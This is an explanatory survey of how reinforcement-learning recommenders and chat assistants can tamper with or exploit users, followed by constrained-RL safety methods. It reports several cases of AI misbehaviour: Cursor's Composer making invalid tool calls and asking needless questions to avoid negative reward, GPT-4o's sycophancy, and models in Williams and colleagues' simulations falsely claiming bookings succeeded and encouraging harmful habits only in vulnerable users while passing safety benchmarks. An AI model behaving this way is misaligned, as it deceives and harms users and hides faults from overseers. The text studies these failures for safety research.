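By the rule of thumb from the first section, a discount factor of 10/13 corresponds to a horizon of only about four items. Polarising the user takes ten partisan items on average, but showing them can be worthwhile without certainty of success. Each partisan item lowers expected clicks by 0.1 now, with a one-in-ten chance of raising them by 0.3 on every later item.

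A platform that counted only clicks would see the partisan policy as an improvement over the balanced one. Averaged over many users, the partisan policy has a higher click rate from the fourth item onwards and more total clicks from the seventh.

A recommender that optimises only for the next click shows this user balanced items, but it can still polarise her by accident. If it explores by showing a partisan item one time in twenty, about 63% of users will be polarised after 200 items. It will then show those users partisan items, because they now click on them more. Tampering, in the sense used here, means a learned policy that depends on the gain from changing users. This recommender's policy does not depend on that gain, although the outcome looks like tampering.

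### What a simulated recommender learned

Kasirzadeh and Evans define tampering as learnable if a recommender can affect a user's hidden preferences and would increase its expected reward by doing so. A recommender exploits tampering if its policy differs anywhere from the one that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations could not change preferences. Under these definitions, showing someone political articles is not tampering if the recommender trained in that world would have shown her the same ones.

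They then built a simulation to see whether a standard algorithm would exploit it. A recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The user is represented by three numbers, her probabilities of clicking on an item from each source. There were five users in training:

| Simulated user | Left-wing item | Centrist item | Right-wing item |
|---|---|---|---|
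| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

In the simulation, partisan users become more partisan when they see items from the opposing side. Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing item, the simulation multiplies her probability of clicking on left-wing items by a random factor that averages more than 1, and caps the resulting probability at 0.75. Right-wing users change in the same way when they see left-wing items, while centrist users don't change.

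The recommender never observes these probabilities. Its state consists of six counts: the number of items shown from each source and the number of those the user clicked on. It receives a reward of 1 for each click, with a discount factor of 0.999, so a click on the last item counts for about 97% of a click on the first. It learns by Q-learning, which estimates the return from each action in each state and updates the estimates from experience. Commercial systems would use a neural network for these estimates. Kasirzadeh and Evans used the simpler version because it provably converges to the best policy, so if it had not learned to tamper, that would have meant tampering did not increase the return.

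The researchers tested the trained recommender on 10,000 episodes with each user. In the first quarter of each episode, it mainly showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing items, which revealed their leanings. In the second quarter, it mainly showed them right-wing items, although they seldom clicked on these. In the second half, it mainly showed left-wing items, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed the centrist user what he already preferred. The same three phases appeared with four users who were not part of the training, and again when the researchers repeated the training.

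This tampering can increase total clicks. Suppose, for illustration, that each right-wing item shown to a strong left user multiplies their probability of clicking a left-wing item by 1.1. Seven right-wing items then raise that probability from 0.4 to the ceiling of 0.75. Those seven items get 0.7 clicks on average and the remaining 23, all left-wing, get about 17, for a total of about 18. Thirty left-wing items with no tampering would get 12.

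The result therefore depends heavily on the assumed user model. In that model, the recommender can raise engagement by changing users, this effect never weakens or reverses, and no user leaves because the recommendations are bad. An algorithm that converges to the best policy will change users if the gain is large enough. However, the recommender learned how to do this, and which way to push each user, from click counts alone, without any description of users' opinions, and that finding was not built into the model.

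Kasirzadeh and Evans based the effect on a 2018 study by Christopher Bail and colleagues, which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. They call their version greatly simplified and say the experiment is less informative about how tampering would appear in a real system. They suggest more varied content, longer episodes, and users whose preferences also change for outside reasons.

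Their comparison with a simpler policy is harder to interpret. The simpler policy recommended ten items at random and then kept to whichever source had done best so far. It earned about as much as the trained recommender. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training led to tampering even though a policy that did not aim at tampering could earn similar rewards. However, about three of the ten random items come from the opposing side, so the simpler policy also polarised people before it settled on a source. Its high reward therefore does not show that a recommender could earn as much without changing its users. Retraining the recommender on users who never change, as the second definition requires, would give a cleaner comparison.

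The simulation also shows that platforms could miss polarisation if they check for filter bubbles by measuring how varied a person's feed is. The recommender mostly showed left-wing users right-wing content while it was polarising them, so their feeds could still score well for variety over the whole session.

*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) extended the idea to recommenders whose rewards were designed to encourage manipulation of simulated users' beliefs. This is misuse rather than a side effect, because the operator wants the change. Sparr's stated aim was to draw attention to a possible future use, not to prove that anyone is doing it now.

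Results like these depend heavily on how the simulated person works, and *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) makes the same point about recommender simulations in general. Jiang's viewer becomes more extreme by seeing what she likes, whereas Kasirzadeh and Evans's users become more extreme by seeing what they dislike. A recommender that varied the feed to protect Jiang's viewer could therefore harm Kasirzadeh and Evans's users.

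### Creators adapt to the ranking

Recommenders also change the content that creators make. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models this as a game in which creators can attract clicks by improving their content or by using tricks such as misleading headlines. It examines the equilibrium, where no creator can gain by changing approach while the others keep theirs.

If the set of videos is fixed, a perfect ranking by engagement produces the most engagement by definition, but once creators adapt, it can produce less than ranking directly by quality. In the model, the average quality of content at equilibrium also falls as tricks become harder to use. A platform that cracks down on clickbait therefore can't assume that creators will put the effort they save into better videos.

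Acharya and Vangala (2024), in *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems*, find that creators who compete for engagement specialise. Each creator concentrates on a single feature in the numerical description that the recommender uses to match content with people, and different creators choose different features. The platform can then offer plenty of variety even though each channel offers little, so the variety in a person's feed depends more on how the recommender mixes channels.

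*Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024) models a platform where creators decide how much to produce. In this model, even a recommender that optimises only for users' satisfaction can discourage creators from producing, which may leave users with less to watch later. The paper proposes adjusting how much the recommender explores, which trades some immediate satisfaction for more participation by creators.

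These effects are hard to detect in an ordinary A/B test, in which a platform gives a new recommender to a small share of users and compares them with everyone else. If only 1% of viewers see the new ranking, creators have little reason to change their videos for it. The test therefore measures how viewers respond to the existing videos, but a full launch would also change which videos creators make.

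### What is known of YouTube's recommender

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a reinforcement learning recommender that Google ran on YouTube and reports tests on live traffic. The recommender used REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. Videos that nobody clicked on earned no reward, and the system added up rewards over the 4 to 10 hours after a recommendation. It was one of many programs that picked candidate videos from a catalogue of millions, and a separate model ranked the candidates before viewers saw them.

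The system learned mainly from logs of what earlier recommenders had shown, so without correction it would favor items they had shown often. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with ten items worth 1 to 10 points. An old recommender shows the worst item ten times as often as the best, and frequency falls in even steps as value rises. A new policy that learns from those logs without correction chooses each item in proportion to its value times how often it appeared. It therefore chooses the best item $10 \times 1/220$, or 4.5%, of the time, the same as the worst.

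Off-policy correction removes this bias by weighting each logged example by $\pi_{\text{new}}/\pi_{\text{old}}$, the new policy's probability of choosing the video divided by the old recommenders' probability. In the ten-item example, the corrected policy learns to choose the best item every time. On YouTube, the correction nearly tripled the share of nominations from outside the most-nominated videos.

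The team's main innovation, the top-K correction, accounts for the fact that YouTube shows a page of videos rather than one. If the system draws $K$ times and chooses a video with probability $\pi$ each time, the video appears on the page with probability $1-(1-\pi)^K$. The rate at which this rises with $\pi$ gives an extra multiplier for the learning update:

$$\lambda_K = K(1-\pi)^{K-1}$$

The live system used $K = 16$. For a video with a probability of 0.001, the multiplier is 15.8, so a good result raises its probability quickly. At a probability of 0.3, the multiplier is 0.08, because the video is already almost certain to appear and promoting it further would crowd out others. The policy therefore spreads its probability over several good videos.

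| Change tested on YouTube | Watch time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from some randomised recommendations | +0.07% | – |
| Off-policy correction | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K correction | +0.85% | −0.16% |

Each test compared one change with the version YouTube was running at the time, so Chen and colleagues caution that each result describes a single component. Both versions in each test used the same reward, and none of the tests varied how far ahead the system planned. The gains therefore do not show how much watch time came from planning ahead, or whether any came from the system changing its viewers.

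Chen and colleagues interpret the results as signs of greater enjoyment, but they rely on different measures in different tests. When watch time stayed flat and people viewed more videos, the researchers took the extra videos as evidence of enjoyment. When watch time rose and people viewed slightly fewer videos, the researchers took the extra time as evidence of a better experience. Neither measure shows whether people were enjoying themselves or were unable to stop watching.

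The paper reports no limit on how far the system may change a viewer's interests and no measurement of such changes. The safeguards it describes have other purposes. The system explored only among videos it already rated highly, to avoid inappropriate recommendations, and a cap on the correction weights kept learning stable. YouTube may have had other protections, for instance in the ranking model. *Engineering a Safer Recommender System* notes that few studies have systematically examined the safety of recommenders.

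Two features of the design would have unintentionally limited tampering. The system credited a recommendation only with rewards from the next 4 to 10 hours, so it gained nothing from changes in taste that took months to increase rewards. It could still gain from faster changes, since Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation used thirty items, and thirty ten-minute videos take five hours. The correction also left out the weights for later recommendations, to keep the estimates from varying too much. Each video was therefore credited with the rewards that followed under the old recommenders, which makes it harder to learn a plan whose later steps are new. But if the old recommenders already served people whatever they had come to like, the system would still have been rewarded for changing their tastes.

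Newer research restores some of what the YouTube system left out. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) train a music recommender on logged listening sessions and keep the weights for several later steps. They set the discount factor at 0.9. At that value, the partisan policy in the worked example would be worth 5.9 and the balanced one 5. They also say that two deployed recommenders trained with reinforcement learning, OneRec and OxygenREC, learn to agree with a ranking model rather than to maximise long-term reward, so a system that uses reinforcement learning does not necessarily plan ahead.

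The system built by Matveev and colleagues can also plan when it makes a recommendation. A second model, trained on past listening, simulates how the user would respond to the next few songs, and the recommender picks the song with the highest predicted return. They evaluated this with logged data and simulated responses, not with live listeners. If the second model learns a way that songs change people's tastes, the planner can exploit that effect even though nobody designed it to.

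## Assistants trained on their users' reactions

A chat assistant can learn from its users in much the same way as a recommender. Its state is the conversation so far, its action is the next response, and its reward depends on how the user reacts. But a recommender picks from existing videos, while an assistant writes a new response each time, so it can learn to produce whatever wording a user rewards.

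The reward used to train assistants has usually come from paid annotators. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they compare responses, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and its predictions become the reward. Users' reactions are free and far more plentiful, but harder to interpret.

### Turning reactions into reward

The simplest reaction to score is whether someone accepts a suggestion. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate its training with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer accepts with probability $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

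$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The best policy therefore makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, but it follows the same idea. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, they accepted about as many as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

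Conversations are hard to score from users' reactions. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that implicit feedback contains no definite negative examples, since someone who gives no thumbs-up may still have liked the response. The feedback also suffers from selection bias.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes further problems in training Meta's chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The goal was engagement, and the team built models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or reply within ten minutes. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often gave one to the final answer, so the thumbs-up model gave higher scores to long answers than to questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common, so the model gave higher scores to flattery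 too. The team judged these predictions too easy to exploit as a direct reward, so it relied mainly on annotators' preferences and used the predictions only to help choose training examples.

A user's next message carries more information than a thumbs-up. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, give the example of someone who asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet" and complains. Their method shows the model the complaint and recomputes how likely it would have been to write each word, or token, of its original response. The score for token $y_i$ is

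$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $x$ is the conversation before the response, $o$ is the complaint and $y_{<i}$ is the response up to that token. If the complaint lowers the probability of "water" from 0.5 to 0.05, the score is −2.3, and training makes the word less likely next time. After training on 14,000 real conversations, a model with 8 billion parameters raised its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of response quality, from 49.3% to 51.9%. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had mixed results with a different way of using follow-up messages, which helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

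A model that learns from complaints can learn to withhold true statements. If a user objects to a true statement and the model would back down when shown the objection, the update teaches it not to make the statement in the first place.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear, even when it is wrong or unwise. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In experiments reported in the paper's 2025 preprint, people rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than other responses.

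Training on ratings like these can unintentionally amplify sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this happens when sycophantic responses are overrepresented among the model's highest-rated ones. For example, if 30% of a model's responses are sycophantic but 50% of its top-rated responses are, training it to copy the top-rated ones raises the share towards 50%. However, sycophancy may begin before this training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that one study found sycophancy in models before any such training, but that the result did not replicate on OpenAI's base models.

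On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it was trained. OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

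A new signal can change the outcome even with a small weight. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest response at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.7, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the primary signal has weight $1-w$, the flattering response wins when $0.4w > 0.1(1-w)$, or $w > 0.2$. The primary signal could therefore keep almost 80% of the weight and still lose. (These numbers are illustrative.)

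OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release specifically tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but their impressions were the only grounds for holding back the update, and OpenAI launched it. The company later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs ratings among other measures, so the test could reward the same flattery as the training.

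By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over bad behaviour even when A/B results look good.

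OpenAI released several changes together, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs signal. The harm is also hard to measure. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation that identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. That count does not show how much of this harm the update caused.

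In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This would help if people come to regret advice they liked at first. But a longer horizon can also reward user tampering, as it can in a recommender.

### Cursor's live training of Composer

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code at a programmer's request. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor trains the agent on live use. Most coding agents learn in simulated environments. A computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person directing the agent is not, so Cursor uses real programmers' reactions.

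Each training cycle takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the new version and releases it if there are no serious regressions. Because the cycle is short, nearly all the data come from the version being trained. Training on older data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

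In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. The first two figures measure the kind of user reactions that Cursor trains on, so they would not reveal a fault that programmers failed to notice.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. The first involved tool calls, the structured commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so the example could not produce a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

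Suppose a successful attempt earns 1 and a failed one earns −1. If the chance of success is $p$, an attempt earns $2p-1$ on average, which is −0.6 when $p$ is 0.2. A broken call earns 0, so it is better than an attempt on any task where $p$ is below 0.5. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, an attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success.

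The second exploit was to ask needless clarifying questions. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, and a question contained no code to penalise, so Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking about them. Some questions are useful, but the reward function never penalised asking too many, and without a correction the share of responses with edits would have dropped sharply. Engineers noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate of edits, though they did not publish the new formula.

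Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, but this is intentional because a programmer loses little when no suggestion appears. Someone who asks Composer for an edit loses time if it responds with an unnecessary question. Meta's thumbs model had the opposite fault and scored clarifying questions too low. Whether a reward produces too many questions or too few therefore depends on how it scores a response that leaves the task unfinished.

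Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training because real users are trying to get work done and will object. This is plausible for code, which fails visibly when it is wrong, but less convincing for personal advice, where a flattering response may please the person it misleads.

### Simulated users who could be manipulated

Training on users' approval can also produce deliberate-looking manipulation, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found in four simulated settings:

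| Setting | What the simulated user brought | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A problem such as drinking or gambling | Encourage the habit if the user welcomed this |
| Booking | A request for a ticket, using a tool that always failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Doubts about whether to try something harmful | Leave out the dangers |
| Politics | A question that revealed the user's opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

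The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. A second language model played the user and rated each response from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up ratings and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the assistant on both groups, collected new conversations and repeated the process. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

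In these first runs, every user gave ratings that the model could exploit. The researchers then changed the therapy users so that most rewarded good advice and only a minority rewarded encouragement of a bad habit. Background notes described the minority as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when this minority made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

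The model targets vulnerable users because it gains by telling them apart from everyone else. Suppose that encouragement, when it is bad advice, scores 1 point more than good advice with a vulnerable user and 1 point less with anyone else. If two of 100 users are vulnerable, encouraging everyone changes the total by $2-98=-96$, while encouraging only those two raises it by 2.

The model could identify gullible users without being told who they were. When the notes differed only in users' favourite colour, it learned to treat those who liked red as vulnerable and those who liked blue as not. In another version, both groups began with identical information, so the model had to distinguish them through conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

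Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by mixing in ordinary safety data. This had little effect on the therapy model, even when the data made up 75% of the training set. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety benchmarks, which could give developers false confidence.

They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried four versions of this filter. These often reduced the harm, but none worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the trained model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder to detect.

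Published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the harmful behaviour. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original, presumably because the benchmark questions lacked the cues that triggered that behaviour.

The simulation does not show how common this would be among real people. The researchers acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail, or for harmful choices in the advice setting to lead to good experiences and higher ratings. They call the behaviour feedback gaming because the model mostly exploits how people already give ratings, without necessarily changing their preferences in a lasting way. The behaviour did not depend on long-term planning. Most conversations had only one or two turns, and experiments with up to ten turns were too unstable to produce noticeably more harm.

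### Evidence from real users

The simulation assumes that some people approve of responses that harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their own values. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common of these problems. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received thumbs-up ratings more often than average.

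Some people sent messages that Claude had drafted for partners or relatives and regretted it afterwards. A rating given when the draft appeared would not have reflected that regret. But the study mostly measured the potential for harm, and it did not test whether training on ratings caused the pattern. People who submit ratings may also differ from other users.

Experiments offer more direct evidence that people can rate bad advice highly. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites a study by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advisers had a hidden objective. The advisers made the odds of people choosing an inferior option five to eight times as high, yet participants still rated them as helpful. The researchers gave these advisers their objective, whereas the models in the simulation learned from feedback to manipulate.

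Conversation length is an equally risky reward. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued for more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest as after other messages. They also ran longer after the chatbot misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient. This may be because people who were already attached to the chatbot talked more, but a system rewarded for longer conversations would favour such messages either way.

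Personalised training could make targeting easier. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) proposes a reward model that uses a description of each user, drawn from past conversations. For someone who likes statistics, it gives higher scores to responses that include them. If the description records that someone welcomes reassurance about gambling, the same method could reward the assistant for providing it.

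## First view: keep the system within fixed limits

Control engineers and many safe-learning researchers would name the states that a system must never enter, keep it out of them, and let it optimise freely everywhere else. In a data centre, for example, the air that cools the computers must stay below a certain temperature. *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (2017) points out that operators know they can normally keep it there by running the fans and water flow very high, though this is expensive. A learned controller can therefore look for savings, as long as it can still switch to those settings in time.

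One argument for this view is that engineers can set a limit without deciding how to trade harm against savings. To cap a room's temperature, they only need to know where the danger begins. If they put overheating into the reward instead, they have to decide how many kilowatt-hours a degree is worth, and the controller will overheat the room whenever doing so saves more than that.

Another argument is that a separate program can enforce the limit. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) use a checker to enforce safety while the learner optimizes performance, so the guarantee depends very little on how the learner works. In Pan and colleagues' highway simulation, only the larger networks stopped a car on the ramp. A checker that prohibited this would have worked for networks of any size, but only if someone had anticipated the behavior.

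### Limits on average cost

The standard mathematical form of this view is the constrained Markov decision process. It keeps the states, actions and rewards of ordinary reinforcement learning and adds one or more costs, each with a limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the problem as

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

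where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $J_C(\pi)$ is its expected total cost, discounted in the same way, and $d$ is the limit. In a heated room, the cost might be 1 for every minute above 27 °C.

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty and adjusts the size of the penalty during training. It uses a multiplier $\nu$, which usually starts at 0, and repeats three steps:

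1. Find the policy that maximises reward minus $\nu$ times cost, or at least improve the current policy by that measure.
2. Run the policy and measure its average cost.
3. Replace $\nu$ with $\nu + \alpha(J_C(\pi) - d)$, or with 0 if that is negative. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how fast the multiplier changes.

Suppose that a risky policy earns 10 per run at a cost of 4, and a cautious one earns 9 at no cost. The limit is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The risky policy scores higher whenever $\nu$ is below 0.25, so training proceeds as follows:

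| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier $\nu$ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Policy | Risky | Cautious | Risky | Cautious | Cautious | Cautious | Risky |
| Cost | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

From round 4 onwards, three cautious rounds alternate with one risky round. The average cost over each cycle is exactly 1, but the cost in the risky round is four times the limit.

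Achiam and colleagues saw similar behaviour in simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a safe area. The multiplier method usually met the limit by the end of training but often corrected too much or too little before then. A four-legged robot stayed close to its limit until it learned to run at about the 350th round. Its safety violations then jumped because the multiplier could not rise fast enough to deter the new behaviour. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept simpler robots within the limit but could greatly reduce their reward.

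Their own method, constrained policy optimisation, calculates a new multiplier for every update. It considers only small changes to the policy and picks the one that most improves the reward while keeping the predicted cost within the limit. If no such change exists, it makes one that only reduces the cost. Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost after an update satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

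where $\delta$ is the largest permitted change in the policy, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\varepsilon$ is the most that the new policy's choice of action can change the expected cost from any one state. For $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is $d + 140$. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so with these illustrative numbers the guarantee rules out nothing. In the experiments, the method did far better than its bound and kept the cost close to the limit.

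A designer could instead use a fixed penalty. In one of Achiam and colleagues' tasks, a penalty weight of 1 led the robot to ignore the limit, while a weight of 5 made it so cautious that it never learned to earn any reward. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a fixed penalty with a well-chosen weight performed about as well as their constrained method. But the right weight depended heavily on the task, and they knew of no way to choose it in advance.

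Newer methods are meant to make training steadier near the limit. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) increases the penalty gradually so that the policy slows down before it reaches the limit. *CSPO* (2026) changes the update so that, under certain conditions, any violation above a threshold must shrink.

A controller that learns on the real system can still take many unsafe actions before its training settles. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training the policy on old logs. The policy takes two numbers as inputs, a target for reward and a target for safety penalties. Its actual penalties often miss the target, so after deployment the method cautiously adjusts only those two numbers. Wachi and colleagues prove that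 this is safe with high probability under certain conditions. One is that each action has a nearly certain result, which is more reasonable to assume for a robot arm than for a person watching videos.

### Rare disasters

A limit on average cost permits rare disasters. Suppose the cost is the number of minutes a room overheats, and the limit is an average of 1 per run. A policy can meet that limit by overheating the room for 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours, in one run out of 1,000 and not at all in the others.

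A designer could instead limit the probability of a violation. Mestres and colleagues require the system to stay in its safe states for the whole run with probability at least $1-\delta$. With $\delta = 0.01$, the same policy still passes, because it fails in only 0.1% of runs. This kind of limit controls how often failures happen but not how bad they are.

The strictest kind of limit applies to every run. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states it as a requirement that the total cost stay within the limit with probability 1. The policy with the rare disaster fails this requirement. *Saute RL* (2022) trains policies to meet it by adding the unused part of the cost budget to the state, so the policy can become more careful as the budget runs out. The theory uses an infinite penalty for exceeding the budget, but training uses a large finite one, which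 is usually, but not always, a good approximation.

A strict enough limit on an average can also limit a probability. Suppose a policy may average at most 0.05 unsafe steps per run. Any run that becomes unsafe has at least one unsafe step, so at most 5% of runs can become unsafe. But limiting unsafe runs to 5% doesn't guarantee that the average stays within 0.05. A policy that becomes unsafe in 1% of runs, for 100 steps each time, averages one unsafe step per run.

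Discounting weakens this link because unsafe steps late in a run hardly count. According to a formula that Mestres and colleagues prove, a discount factor of 0.99 over a 500-step run weakens the guarantee about thirtyfold, so a guaranteed limit of 1% on the failure rate becomes 30%. Tightening the cost limit by the same factor restores the original guarantee but makes the policy more cautious.

Mestres and colleagues trained policies in simulation, then ran them on a humanoid robot and a small drone. Learning tended to stall when they trained on the probability of a violation, possibly because the signal was too sparse, so they penalized each unsafe step instead. The resulting policies broke their limits much less often than those from ordinary training, but the experiments did not meet all the conditions of the proof. One condition sets a minimum number of trial runs before each update,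 which grows with the size of the policy. For a network with 100,000 parameters and moderate accuracy, the minimum can be about 350 million runs.

### Checking every action

Other methods check each action before it takes effect. Alshiekh and colleagues call their checker a shield and build it before training starts. They write down the rules and a simplified model of everything the environment might do. They then treat control as a game against the environment and calculate the states from which the controller can always avoid breaking a rule, whatever the environment does within the model. The shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the system in those states.

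Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. When the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in every second, and consumers draw off up to 1 litre a second. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. If it opens when the tank holds 94 litres, three seconds at the highest inflow could add 6 litres and fill the tank. The shield therefore prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. When the water gets too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds at least 4 litres.

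The shield acts before any sign of an overflow. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this to a car that has to brake long before it reaches the edge of a cliff. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, because it blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then force a violation. More environments fit a vaguer model, so the shield blocks more actions.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes three ways to deal with an unsafe action. Suppose a room is at 25 °C, each kilowatt of heating warms it by 0.5 °C per step, and the limit is 27 °C. The learned policy outputs a heating power of 5 kW, which would heat the room to 27.5 °C.

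| Method | What it does | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Offers the policy only safe actions | The policy chooses between 0 and 4 kW |
| Replacement | Substitutes some safe action | The heater might switch off |
| Projection | Substitutes the nearest safe action | The heater runs at 4 kW |

Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, use projection with a model in which the effect of an action is linear. If the model predicts that action $a$ will bring the limited quantity to $c + g^\top a$, and the limit is $C$, the nearest safe action to the policy's choice $a_\pi$ is

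$$a^* = a_\pi - \frac{\max(0,\; c + g^\top a_\pi - C)}{\|g\|^2}\, g$$

In the heating example, the prediction exceeds the limit by 0.5 degrees and $g$ is 0.5, so the correction is $0.5/0.25 \times 0.5 = 1$ kW. Computing it takes only basic arithmetic.

A policy that trains behind a shield may come to depend on it. If the learner gets the reward from the corrected action, it has no reason to stop proposing the unsafe one. If it is punished for unsafe proposals instead, it may learn to avoid them, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that the final policy could still make some. In both cases, the shield has to stay on after training.

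### Control barrier functions

Projecting onto the limit itself can come too late. The room in the example could reach 27 °C with its radiators still hot and keep warming after the heater turns off. A control barrier function slows the system as it approaches the limit.

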